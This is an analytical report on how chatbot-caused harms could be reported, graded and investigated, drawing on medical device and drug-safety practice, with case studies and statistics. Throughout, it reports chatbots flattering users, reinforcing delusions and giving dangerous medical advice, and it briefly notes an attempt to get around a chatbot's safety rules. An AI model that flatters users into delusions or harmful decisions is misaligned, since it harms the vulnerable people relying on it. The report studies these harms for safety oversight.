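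Many of these laws may not apply to ChatGPT. MultiState notes that most of them exempt systems whose main purpose is not companionship, including virtual assistants. Coverage would then depend on a product's purpose, as it does in device law.

Another California proposal would have required something closer to an investigation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, if a chatbot detected two credible threats of suicide or violence from the same user within 72 hours, the operator would have had to stop the conversation until a human moderator had read the messages in context and recorded what to do. The operator would still have reported to the state only once a year.

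State attorneys general have asked companies for much more than these laws require. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies about chatbots that flatter users or encourage delusions. They asked the companies to publicly log incidents and corrective measures, notify users who had seen potentially harmful replies, and recall products they could not make safe. Like device law, the letter covered both reporting and correction, but it was not legally binding.

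## Which harms should be reported, and how can a link to the chatbot be judged?

The Code of Federal Regulations treats every claim on a medical device's label, such as a glucose meter's stated accuracy, as a performance specification, so the maker defines most malfunctions in advance. General-purpose chatbots are sold without such precise claims, so a reporting scheme for them would need another standard for malfunctions.

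### What a malfunction could be

A regulator could judge a chatbot against the rules of behaviour that its developer publishes, against named safeguards such as a crisis-line message for suicidal users, or against what a competent human adviser would answer. Consider how these standards would apply to three invented cases:

- A father asks how much paracetamol to give his baby, and the chatbot names ten times the right dose.
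- A man talks to a chatbot every night for five months about a code he believes he has found in the prime numbers. It congratulates him each time, and he ends up in a psychiatric ward.
- A student writing an essay asks what dose of a sleeping pill is dangerous. The answer is correct, and six weeks later she takes an overdose.

| Standard | Tenfold dose | Months of reinforced delusion | Correct answer, later misused |
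|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of the developer's published rules | Yes, if the rules require accuracy | Probably, if the rules forbid flattery | No, unless the rules forbid giving the information |
| Failure of a named safeguard | Only if a safeguard checks doses | Only if a safeguard covers delusions or very long use | No, if she showed no sign of risk |
| Answer no competent adviser would give | Yes | Hard to tell from any single reply | No |

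Published rules cover the most chatbot behavior, but the developer writes them. A company could reduce its count of malfunctions by deleting its rule against flattery, without changing its chatbot. Reviewers would also disagree about whether a chatbot had broken a rule. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), pairs of clinicians coded 185 accounts of harm that users and relatives had sent to a support group, the Human Line Project. The pairs agreed 73.5% of the time on whether the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Their kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.52. The clinicians were reading short recollections, so reviewers with full transcripts might agree more often.

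It is easier to check whether a safeguard worked, because the crisis message either appeared or did not. But a developer with no safeguards would have no safeguard failures to report. The scheme would also need a rule for what counts as one malfunction. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark of simulated mental health conversations in which models offered a safety intervention in only about 40% of the turns that called for one. If every missed turn were a malfunction, one long conversation could produce hundreds, so it would make more sense to count conversations.

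The physicians who worked with Draelos and colleagues applied something close to the competent-adviser standard. They called an answer problematic if it fell below what a board-certified specialist would write, and unsafe if acting on it could hurt the patient. Advice to drink salty broth when sick, for example, is unsafe for a week-old baby. Depending on the chatbot, they found 21.6% to 43.2% of the answers problematic, more than three times the share they found unsafe. If every problematic answer were reportable, a scheme would cover an enormous number of ordinary answers. It would need a limit like the one in device law, which excludes malfunctions that are unlikely to cause serious harm.

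The competent-adviser standard works badly for the man with the prime numbers, because no profession involves talking to the same person every night for five months. The fault is in the sequence of congratulations, each of which might look like ordinary kindness on its own. A sensible scheme would probably use the competent-adviser standard for factual advice and the published rules for long conversations, and treat a failed safeguard as a malfunction in either case.

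The chatbot's correct answer to the student is not a malfunction under any of the three standards. Her overdose could still be reportable under rules like those for medical devices, which also cover user error. The definition of a malfunction therefore matters most when nobody is hurt, as when the father doubts the dose and reads the packet.

### Which harms to include

A paracetamol overdose fits the US definition of a serious injury well, but psychosis fits it awkwardly, because the definition requires danger to life, permanent damage, or treatment needed to prevent such damage. If a man recovers fully after three weeks in a psychiatric ward, his doctors may be unable to show that the treatment prevented lasting damage. Virginia's shelved bill avoided this problem by listing psychiatric emergencies as reportable harms.

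Many of the harms people complain about are not medical injuries. Of the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, 56.8% described social isolation, 33.0% the breakdown of a relationship and 16.8% the loss of a job. Four accounts described a suicide. Divorce and unemployment have so many causes that individual reports of them would be nearly impossible to assess. Such harms would be better suited to something like the EU's trend reports.

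Who can report also affects which harms get reported. Relatives and friends were 37.9 percentage points more likely than the affected people to describe a loss of insight, meaning that the person no longer recognised the beliefs as part of an illness. Some of this gap may exist because relatives wrote about more severe cases, but a person in the middle of a delusion also has little reason to report a problem. A scheme that accepted reports only from users would miss many of these cases.

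### Why suspicion is enough for a report

Device law requires only reasonable suspicion because a single case seldom settles whether the product was at fault. Investigators typically need more than one case report to identify a safety signal, according to *Clinical assessment* by the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), a Swedish institution that analyses reports of side effects from around the world. If every company waited for proof, each might hold a few inconclusive cases and nobody would see them together. Philips handled complaints about its breathing machines in much this way.

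The argument is stronger for chatbots because the science is less settled. Au Yeung and colleagues use the term "AI-associated psychosis" because nobody has established that chatbots cause psychosis. A duty to report only harms that chatbots are proven to cause would produce almost no reports of psychosis, and researchers would lack the cases they need to investigate whether chatbots cause it.

Reporting based on suspicion still needs a limit, and a chatbot scheme could adopt device law's rule that a medically qualified person can rule out a link. That person might be a pharmacist for the baby's overdose and a psychiatrist for the man's delusion. A developer's engineers could explain how the model produced a reply, but they are not qualified to judge its effect on the man.

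### How assessors grade a case

Drug-safety assessors grade the strength of the link after a report arrives. One of the most widely used systems, which the World Health Organization (WHO) and UMC developed, has six categories. They are easiest to understand through an example, such as a woman who gets a rash while taking an antibiotic:

- *Certain:* the rash clears when she stops the drug and returns when she restarts it, and nothing else explains it.
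- *Probable:* the rash clears when she stops and other causes are unlikely, but she has not restarted the drug.
- *Possible:* the timing fits, but she also has a virus that causes rashes.
- *Unlikely:* the timing fits poorly, and she has just changed her washing powder.
- *Conditional:* the assessors are waiting for more information, such as an allergy test.
- *Unassessable:* the report lacks essential details and nobody can obtain them.

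Even for drugs, assessors can rarely be certain that the drug caused the adverse event. In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts graded cases from FDA's database of drug reports. The first 50 cases contained 325 pairs of a drug and an adverse event, and the experts rated none certain. The researchers then deliberately added five cases with at least one certain pair. In the final set of 337 pairs, 60.8% were unlikely, 25.8% probable, 11.6% possible and 1.5% certain. Each case involved several drugs, which helps explain why so many pairs were unlikely.

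The experts disagreed too much in a first trial run and had to discuss how to interpret the criteria before their agreement became adequate. On the main set they reached a kappa of 0.76.

Ha and colleagues tested whether language models could do the grading instead. The best setup reached a kappa of 0.64 with the experts but did poorly on the "possible" category. That would be a serious weakness for chatbot cases, because many of them would probably be graded "possible".

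### Which criteria work for a conversation

*Adverse drug reactions* explains that doctors judge whether a drug caused a reaction partly by the reaction's timing, the pattern of illness, test results and what happens when the patient restarts the drug. Some of these criteria apply to chatbots much better than others.

Stopping and restarting use of a chatbot is a poor test of whether it contributed to harm. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that clinicians ask how a patient responded to time away from the chatbot. The answer is useful but hard to interpret. The man with the prime numbers probably stopped using the chatbot when he entered hospital, where he also began sleeping properly and taking antipsychotic medicine. If he improved, any of these changes could be the reason. If he did not, the chatbot could still have contributed, because a belief can persist after the conversation that encouraged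 it has ended.

Nobody could ethically restart the conversations to see whether he relapsed. If he resumed them himself and became ill again, the illness might have returned first and led him back to the chatbot. Such evidence is scarce even for drugs. Ha and colleagues found that only 0.4% of the FDA's drug reports in 2024 recorded symptoms that returned when the patient restarted the drug.

Dose is also a poor guide to whether a chatbot caused a harm. A toxicologist can compare the amount of paracetamol in a child's blood with a known harmful level, but nobody knows how many hours of flattery from a chatbot are dangerous. The risk also depends on what the messages say, not just how many there are, since a single message that gives the wrong drug dose can kill.

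Timing remains useful, and chatbot logs can make it unusually precise. If the man told his sister about the code before he opened his account, the chatbot may have strengthened the idea but did not give it to him. Written accounts are much less reliable about dates than logs. Only 86 of the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues studied gave a date for when the harm began.

The transcript is the best evidence, and drug cases have no real equivalent. It can show who introduced an idea, whether the chatbot challenged it and what advice the user received. If the father gave exactly the amount in the chatbot's answer and a blood test confirms the overdose, the link is stronger than in most drug cases, even though nobody would repeat the event to test it. Somebody still has to ask him whether he acted on the answer, because the transcript can't show that.

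Assessors must also consider other explanations. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors that affected the patient's behaviour, treatment and mental state, rather than the main cause. An assessor looking for a single cause might rate such a case only "possible", but it clearly belongs in a scheme that covers cases where the product may have contributed.

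By these criteria, a link to the chatbot would be at least probable for the baby's overdose. For the man's psychosis, it would be possible, or probable if he had no history of illness and the transcript showed the chatbot introducing and defending the delusion. For the student's overdose, it would be possible at most, because the same figure is in reference books and she waited six weeks.

### How many users would die anyway?

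A rule based on deaths has to account for the large number of people who use chatbots. OpenAI had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1.2 billion in December 2026.

The world's suicide rate was 8.9 per 100,000 people in 2021, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). IASP is the International Association for Suicide Prevention. Rounded to 9, that rate gives:

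1,000,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 90,000 suicides a year, or about 250 a day.

With 1.2 billion users, 108,000 deaths a year, or about 300 a day, would be expected even if the chatbot had no effect. Users are not representative of the world's population, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but it would still be very large.

A rule requiring a report of every user's death would cover far more. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* puts suicide at 1.1% of all deaths in 2021. If the same proportion held among a billion users, about 8.2 million of them would die each year from all causes. Reporting all those deaths would produce at least twice as many reports as FDA receives about devices in a year, and nearly all would concern deaths from heart disease, cancer and other causes with no connection to a chatbot.

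Including suicide attempts also sharply increases the number of cases. WHO cites indications that there may be more than 20 attempts for each adult suicide, which would mean at least 1.8 million attempts a year among a billion users. An operator would learn of only a small fraction of them. The number of reports would then depend mostly on how many families wrote to the company, and would provide little information about the chatbot.

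Requiring the death to follow soon after a conversation would not help much. If half of those billion users opened the chatbot every day, about 125 of the 250 people who died by suicide each day would have used it within the previous 24 hours. Such timing is to be expected at this scale, though a grieving family may understandably find it striking.

Requiring a link to the content of a conversation considerably reduces the number of reportable deaths. The proportions in this example are invented, because nobody has published the real ones. If one in ten of the 90,000 people had discussed suicide with the chatbot in their last month, 9,000 deaths would remain. If in one in 20 of those cases the chatbot had described methods, encouraged secrecy or replied in some other way that might have contributed, 450 deaths a year would be reportable. That is slightly more than one a day, which investigators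 could examine.

Such a rule would miss some relevant deaths. A man who believes he is immortal might walk into traffic without ever having mentioned suicide. The rule should therefore cover any content that could plausibly have contributed to the death, including content that reinforced a delusion. The duty to report should begin when the operator learns of both the harm and the content, and investigators should then determine whether the chatbot contributed to the death.

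### How reports become a signal

Once a regulator has thousands of reports, it can look for a product that attracts an unusual share of one kind. A common measure is the *proportional reporting ratio*:

[a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

For an invented comparison of chatbot versions, the letters stand for these numbers of reports:

| | Self-harm reports | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
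| New version | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other versions | c = 20 | d = 1,980 | 2,000 |

Self-harm accounts for 3% of reports about the new version and 1% of reports about the others, a ratio of 3. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7 to 5.3, so chance is a poor explanation. The calculation does not require the number of users, which helps when an operator keeps that number secret. But because the ratio compares shares of reports, it cannot show that users of the new version are three times as likely to harm themselves.

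Publicity could produce the same figure. Suppose the new version would normally have had 10 self-harm reports and 970 others, for a ratio of about 1. Then a newspaper names this version in a story about a suicide, and twenty families who would not otherwise have come forward send in self-harm reports. The ratio rises to 3 even though the chatbot has not changed.

A new reporting button could triple the share of a chatbot version's reports that concern self-harm without any additional reports of self-harm. Suppose 30 of the new version's 3,000 reports concern self-harm, the same 1% share as for the other versions. The operator then redesigns the button so that 2,000 complaints about slow replies and lost files go to a technical help page instead. The regulator now sees 30 self-harm reports among 1,000, or 3%, so the ratio of the new version's share to that of the others is 3.

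The ratio can also miss a danger that all versions share. If every version encouraged self-harm equally often, each would attract the same share of reports and the ratio would be 1.

Publicity has probably affected real data already. Danish researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, reports that they found 181 notes about 126 patients and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. Notes about potentially harmful use became more common over time. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, said in Aarhus University's *New research* that part of the increase was probably due to greater awareness among the staff who wrote the notes. He also thought many cases had gone undetected. Both could be true, so neither the 38 cases nor the increase measures risk.

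The timing of the Human Line Project's reports is also hard to interpret. Most of the dated cases began between April and September 2025. OpenAI acknowledged in April that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and it introduced memory across chats the same month. Morrin and colleagues note the coincidence but add that growing use could explain it. The project began collecting reports on 7 August 2025, so people with recent experiences may also have been more likely to respond.

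A regulator could test such a signal by sorting cases by date of harm instead of date of report and checking whether the increase began before the news coverage. For a series of cases, UMC uses the criteria that Austin Bradford Hill, an English statistician, set out in 1965. They include the strength of an association, its consistency across different data, and whether more exposure leads to more harm.

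Some tests of whether a chatbot caused harm can work for a population even when they fail for one person. An operator cannot restart a man's delusion to test the link, but it can compare harmful replies before and after it withdraws a version from everyone. It can also compare heavy users with light users, though the heavy users may already have been lonelier or more unwell.

### What studies of users have found

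Surveys show that people who use AI more often tend to be somewhat more depressed. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey of 20,847 people from spring 2025. Among daily users, 32.0% had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, daily users had 29% higher odds of such symptoms. Personal use was significantly associated with symptoms, but use for work or school was not.

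Perlis and colleagues stress that depression could lead people to use AI more, and some evidence supports this. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, an October 2025 survey of 1,805 US adults under 50, found that 35.2% used AI at least weekly for mental health support. A chatbot that many people turn to when they feel low will have depressed users even if it does them no harm, just as people who take antidepressants are more depressed than people who do not.

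*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. This single study of one group does not rule out harm to a minority.

Randomised trials avoid this problem because researchers randomly assign who uses the chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some participants chatted with Replika, a companion chatbot, and the others played word games for three weeks. The trial had 183 participants and found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Participants who wanted social connection tended to treat the chatbot as more human, and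 those who treated it as more human reported larger effects on their relationships with people.

Longer use may change whom people want to confide in. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to a five-minute conversation about an emotional experience with either an AI or another person. Those who talked to the AI became more willing to choose one again, even if they had originally asked for a human. The researchers then worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study of 981 people, in which daily conversations shifted preferences from humans towards AI, but only if the conversations became personal. A lasting change in preference might make someone more isolated, though the change itself is not an illness.

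Chatbots can also help people. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* describes a 2025 trial at Dartmouth in which Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, reduced symptoms of depression compared with a waiting list. The result may not apply to general-purpose chatbots, and a waiting list is an easy comparison because people on it receive no treatment. Still, the trial is a reason to count benefits as well as harms before restricting what chatbots may discuss.

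These studies make a large average effect on loneliness over a few weeks less likely, but they provide very little evidence about suicide. At the world rate of about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, we would expect about 0.001 suicides in a three-week trial of 183 people. Detecting a 10% increase in that rate, to 9.9, would take about 18 million people in each group for a year, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The largest operators could give two versions of a chatbot to groups of that size, but they would have to link users' accounts to death records to know who had died.

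## How could a harmful conversation be found and investigated?

An operator can learn about a harmful conversation from the user or a relative, from a clinician, from a lawsuit, or by screening its own records. All four routes are difficult because the conversation is on the operator's servers but the harm usually happens elsewhere. For example, a user who enters a psychiatric ward and one who loses interest in the chatbot both stop typing, so their logs look the same.

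### Four ways to learn of harm

Users can notice faults that a company's own tests miss. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Anthropic's Claude give worse answers. Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that its evaluations had not captured what users were reporting. Those users could tell that the answers were bad, but someone who believes a wrong answer about her medicine has no reason to complain. Her relatives may see that she has changed but not know about the conversation until someone looks at her phone.

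Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing the Black Box* that a clinician cannot reconstruct what a language model told a patient a few hours earlier. But the patient can sometimes show the clinician the chat.

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records, but lawsuits come late and cover few cases. A family can sue only after a grave injury, and it needs a lawyer and enough of the conversation to make a specific allegation. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes one such suit, brought by a mother. In October 2026, the legal group Tech Justice Law announced three more against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

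Automated screening doesn't depend on anyone noticing the harm, but it only detects what people type. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged a Canadian user's account for possible violence. OpenAI banned the account and considered telling the police, but decided the activity fell below its threshold, according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that police allege the user killed eight people and injured about 25 in February 2026.

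The user had also opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after police named her. OpenAI has since changed its thresholds so that it would report a similar case to the police, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*. It is unclear whether ChatGPT contributed to the attack. Screening had identified her eight months earlier but could not predict what she would do.

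People also have to read what the software flags. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages.

### The Parkinson's chatbot study

*Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026) measured what screening catches and what it misses. The study examined jAImes, a free German chatbot that a patient foundation operates. The chatbot answers from 221 selected documents. It is instructed not to diagnose, recommend doses or change a treatment, and to direct suicidal users to emergency services.

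The study covers all 2,035 conversations from 129 days of public use, starting on 11 November 2025. After that period, a separate language model rated every conversation as good, partially adequate or inadequate, and flagged 212 for human review. The researchers added conversations with negative user feedback, bringing the total to 224. One researcher read these and passed 45 to two neurologists, who judged 40 to be false alarms and five to be critical.

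In three of the five critical cases, a user had expressed suicidal thoughts. jAImes gave emergency contacts in two of those conversations but did not follow its crisis protocol properly. In the third, a person with a recent Parkinson's diagnosis received no crisis contacts. The other two cases were a wrong answer about a clinical trial and a conversation that a content filter interrupted, apparently after an attempt to get around the safety rules. The study mentions negative feedback from the user in only one of the five.

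The neurologists also read a random sample of 100 of the 1,803 conversations that the screening model had rated good. They found critical errors in four, all about medicines. In one, jAImes had inappropriately recommended memantine for Parkinson's dementia. In another, it had confused a levodopa preparation with a different drug. Together with the five from the flagged group, these brought the number of confirmed critical conversations to nine.

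Four out of 100 is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 9.8%. If that rate applies to all 1,803 conversations rated good, about 72 of them contained a critical error, with a plausible range of 29 to 177. Lange and colleagues warn against combining the two groups into an overall rate, because they selected each group differently. Still, screening probably missed far more critical conversations than it found. One likely reason is that a fluent answer that names the wrong drug looks normal to anyone who doesn't know the pharmacology, whereas a suicidal message is easy to recognise.

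The random sample of 100 conversations rated good contained no mishandled suicidal conversations, but this is weak reassurance. If 3% of all conversations rated good were mishandled suicidal ones, a sample of that size would still miss them all about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048).

The study also could not establish whether anyone came to harm. jAImes does not collect names, so nobody could follow up with the person who had received no crisis contacts. The researchers reconsidered this anonymity and kept it, because it makes people more willing to disclose stigmatised problems. The operator strengthened the crisis protocol in March 2026, and the same conversation now triggers it.

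### What the study implies for larger chatbots

The 4% figure does not apply to ChatGPT or Claude, because jAImes covers one disease and half of its conversations had at most two user messages. With a general-purpose chatbot, a delusion can develop over months of conversation about almost anything.

The Parkinson's study gives an idea of the work involved. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) cites an OpenAI figure that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. If each of them had one such conversation a week and the study's proportions held, screening would flag about 24 million conversations a week, and specialists would have to assess about 5 million in detail. At ten minutes each, that would occupy about 21,000 specialists full time.

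Random sampling is much more practical at this scale because its precision depends mainly on the size of the sample. If specialists read 10,000 random conversations and found critical errors in 400, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would be about 3.6% to 4.4%, whether the operator had a million conversations or a billion. But this sample would leave nearly all affected users unidentified, and it would probably contain no example of a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. An operator would therefore need screening to look for rare, severe failures, and random samples to measure common ones and check what screening misses.

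### Investigating one conversation

Suppose a telephone company offers its customers a general-purpose chatbot built on another company's model. In August, a woman with bipolar disorder spends three weeks asking it about the side effects of lithium, and it eventually agrees that she no longer needs the drug. She stops taking it on 1 September and deletes the conversations on 5 September. On 20 September she enters hospital with mania. Her brother finds some screenshots on her tablet and writes to the telephone company on 12 October.

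A device maker would have to investigate such a report. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes a procedure for AI systems, though nobody has yet evaluated it across a range of real investigations. Investigators are advised to start with the evidence that will disappear soonest, so the telephone company should stop any automatic deletion and copy the records it still has.

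The brother's screenshots are useful but may be misleading. *VCT* (2026), which proposes a tamper-evident record of conversations, notes that ordinary logs miss regenerated answers, deleted sessions and selective sharing. If the woman asked for a new answer three times until the chatbot agreed with her, the screenshot may show only the last answer.

Investigators also need the parts of the model's input that the user never saw, which can include the operator's hidden instructions, memories from earlier chats and documents the software retrieved. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that the full input usually disappears after the request unless the operator logs it. According to OpenAI, even ChatGPT's temporary chats, which do not appear in a user's history, can draw on existing memories and custom instructions.

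Next, investigators have to identify what produced the answers. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend recording the exact model and system version, along with settings such as temperature, which controls how much replies vary. They also want companies to log changes between versions. The paper is about agents, but these records would be just as useful for a chatbot.

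A version name may not be enough to identify the system that produced a reply. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms, and one of the 2025 bugs was specific to Google's chips. Two people using the same model on the same day could therefore have had different results. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for *model version attestation*, a verifiable, time-stamped record that links a reply to the model version and configuration that produced it.

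Investigators can replay the conversation up to a chosen point and generate the next reply many times. If the chatbot gives the dangerous answer 2% of the time, they need about 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They can also change one thing at a time, for example by removing the user's stored memories, to see whether the rate falls. This method tests individual replies, but it cannot show how the user would have responded to a different answer.

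Replaying a conversation is informative only if the model has not changed. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, calls rerunning a prompt a month later "a new experiment", because companies change the models they host. A recorder can preserve the original reply, but it can't show how often the model would have given that reply.

The cause could lie in training, a safeguard or the interface, and each would need a different correction. For example, training may have rewarded agreement with the user, a filter for medical advice may have failed, or the memory feature may have added her wish to stop lithium to the model's context each day.

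The fault may lie in the product around the model rather than in the model itself. When users complained in 2026 that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, had become worse, the company traced the problems to three changes, according to Fortune (2026). InfoQ (2026) describes these as changes to the product around the model, including a limit on the length of the model's answers. Anthropic's internal tests had caught none of them.

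Causes can also combine. Ezell and colleagues recall OpenAI's explanation that several changes, each of which looked beneficial separately, may together have made a version of GPT-4o excessively flattering. A model may also give harmful advice while working as its developer built it to.

Finally, the operator has to estimate how many other users received similar advice. Suppose it finds 40,000 conversations about stopping lithium, each with a different user. If the 2% rate applied to all of them, about 800 people would have received the dangerous answer. But that rate comes from replaying one woman's conversation, so investigators should also read a sample of the others. Clinicians would have to judge separately whether the advice caused her relapse.

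Deleted logs and retired models damage the investigation in different ways:

| Step | Evidence lost if the logs are gone | Evidence lost if the model version is retired |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the conversation | Deleted and regenerated answers, hidden instructions, memories | None, if the operator logged the full input |
| Identify the version | The link between her chat and the version that answered | A working copy to compare with the records |
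| Replay the conversation | The exact input | How often the model gave the dangerous answer |
| Find the cause | How the advice developed and whether a safeguard activated | Results of changing one factor at a time |
| Count other users | The number of similar conversations | The failure rate to apply to them |

### Privacy and deletion

The lithium conversations may be deleted before the operator hears about them. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says the company schedules a deleted chat for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal obligations and chats it has already separated from the user's account. Neither the user nor OpenAI's support staff can restore a deleted chat. If the telephone company had the same policy, the woman's chats would normally be gone by 5 October, a week before her brother wrote.

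The developer may have even less of a record. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company deletes records after 30 days for businesses that use its models through a programming interface, and never logs conversations for those with a zero-retention agreement.

A company could keep every conversation in case one needs to be investigated. In 2025 the court in The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to retain consumer chats indefinitely, including those that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy commitments, and the obligation ended on 26 September 2025. The privacy concern is real, although OpenAI had an interest in winning that argument. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, and some might stop asking for help if they knew they could never delete what they typed.

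Liu and Liu suggest a compromise for health chatbots. If a user does not agree to the company keeping a sensitive conversation, the company could briefly hold an encrypted copy with restricted access, then delete it automatically unless someone reports possible harm. Under Adam's Law, some record-keeping also depends on learning of harm, but only for children.

Harm may be discovered only after the conversation has been deleted. A two-week buffer would have deleted the lithium conversations before the woman entered hospital. Liu and Liu also warn that extending their scheme to general-purpose chatbots could require continuous scanning for health content, which creates another privacy risk.

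Privacy controls can also hinder a company's own engineers. During the 2025 bugs, Anthropic restricted its engineers' access to user conversations, especially those users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic acknowledged that this kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs.

### Searching logs without reading them

Anthropic has a tool, Anthropic Insights, that lets researchers study conversations without any person reading them. A researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for each conversation, and the researcher sees only the categories of answers and their sizes. In 2026 Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies, each using about 250,000 conversations. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then tried for two weeks to identify users from the results and failed.

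The tool's privacy protections limit its use for vigilance. The tool drops categories below a minimum size or merges them with others. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear only two or three times in such a sample, so it would probably disappear from the results. The tool also draws a new random sample for each study, so researchers cannot follow one user from a first suspicion to a delusion. The 2026 studies excluded business customers and companies that build on Claude, so they would not have covered a chatbot like the telephone company's.

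Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) advises against using the tool's open-ended categories to measure how common harms are. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude tends to name a problem even when there was none. Researchers cannot check the conversations, so they may not notice that a question was badly worded. Anthropic removed the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected this had happened. Such a tool could reveal a widespread problem, but someone would still have to read the woman's conversation to investigate her case.

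### Who holds the evidence

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe an invented case in which a financial firm's chatbot steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs and instructions but cannot inspect the model. The developer can examine the model and its training data. A regulator initially sees only the harmful answers and whatever the companies provide. The developer can trace the cause with high confidence, the firm with medium confidence and the regulator with low confidence.

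jAImes had a similar division. A foundation operated it, a small company built it, and Anthropic and Mistral had developed the models it used. Its privacy settings prevented outside suppliers from retaining data, so the model developers could not have found the failed crisis response by searching old logs.

Llama and other open-weight models can run on a user's own computer, where the developer cannot see the conversations. But the developer also cannot withdraw that copy of the model, which can make it easier to replay a conversation later. If the user's family keeps the computer, investigators may have the exact model and, if the software saved it, the whole conversation.

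Ezell and colleagues write that developers often hold the best evidence but have poor incentives to share some of their findings. Users may also distrust a company's account of its own failure. After Anthropic explained the problems with Claude Code, Fortune quoted a user who did not trust that the company had fixed them all.

The founder of the company that built jAImes co-wrote the Parkinson's study. To limit this conflict of interest, only neurologists with no ties to the company or the foundation decided which conversations were critical. But the founder had written the criteria that the screening model used to flag conversations. The random sample was valuable partly because it tested what those criteria missed.

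### Testing from outside

Researchers who cannot see the logs can still test the public product. Gorijavolu and colleagues tried to find out whether chatbots give different health answers to different people, and whether they become more flattering as a conversation continues. They created simulated users with different locations, beliefs and social circumstances, and turned questionnaires about vaccination and reproductive health into conversations. They met five obstacles:

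- Simple factual questions produced stable answers, which hid flattery that developed over several messages.
- The researchers could not tell whether location, account history or memory affected an answer, or always reset a chatbot to a clean state.
- Terms of service, usage limits and bot detection restricted large tests, and the version for programmers may behave differently from the public one.
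- Accuracy scores missed tone and omissions, while AI judges might share the tested models' preference for agreeable answers.
- Models changed without traceable version identifiers, so nobody could reliably repeat a test.

They want developers to disclose which user information can influence health answers, publish version identifiers and meaningful change logs, and protect responsible researchers from bans and lawsuits. They also recommend ongoing monitoring like that used for medical devices.

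Their conclusion that no reliable framework for independent evaluation exists rests largely on one team's difficulties, and they do not report how much the answers varied. AISI's investigation of Claude Mythos 5 suggests that outsiders can do detailed work when a developer cooperates. Developers also have legitimate reasons to restrict automated accounts, because thousands of simulated patients can look like an attack. Better outside testing could show that a chatbot tends to agree with patients who want to stop a medicine, but it would not recover what the chatbot told this woman in the lithium conversation.

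### Monitoring by capability

A chatbot has too many uses for an operator to monitor each one separately. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose *capability-based monitoring*, in which hospitals group tasks by the ability they require, such as summarising or translating. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, write notes from consultations and prepare discharge instructions. The model occasionally leaves out information in each task. Staff discover that it fails on very long inputs only when they look at the errors from all three tasks together. They can then fix the problem for all three by shortening the text first.

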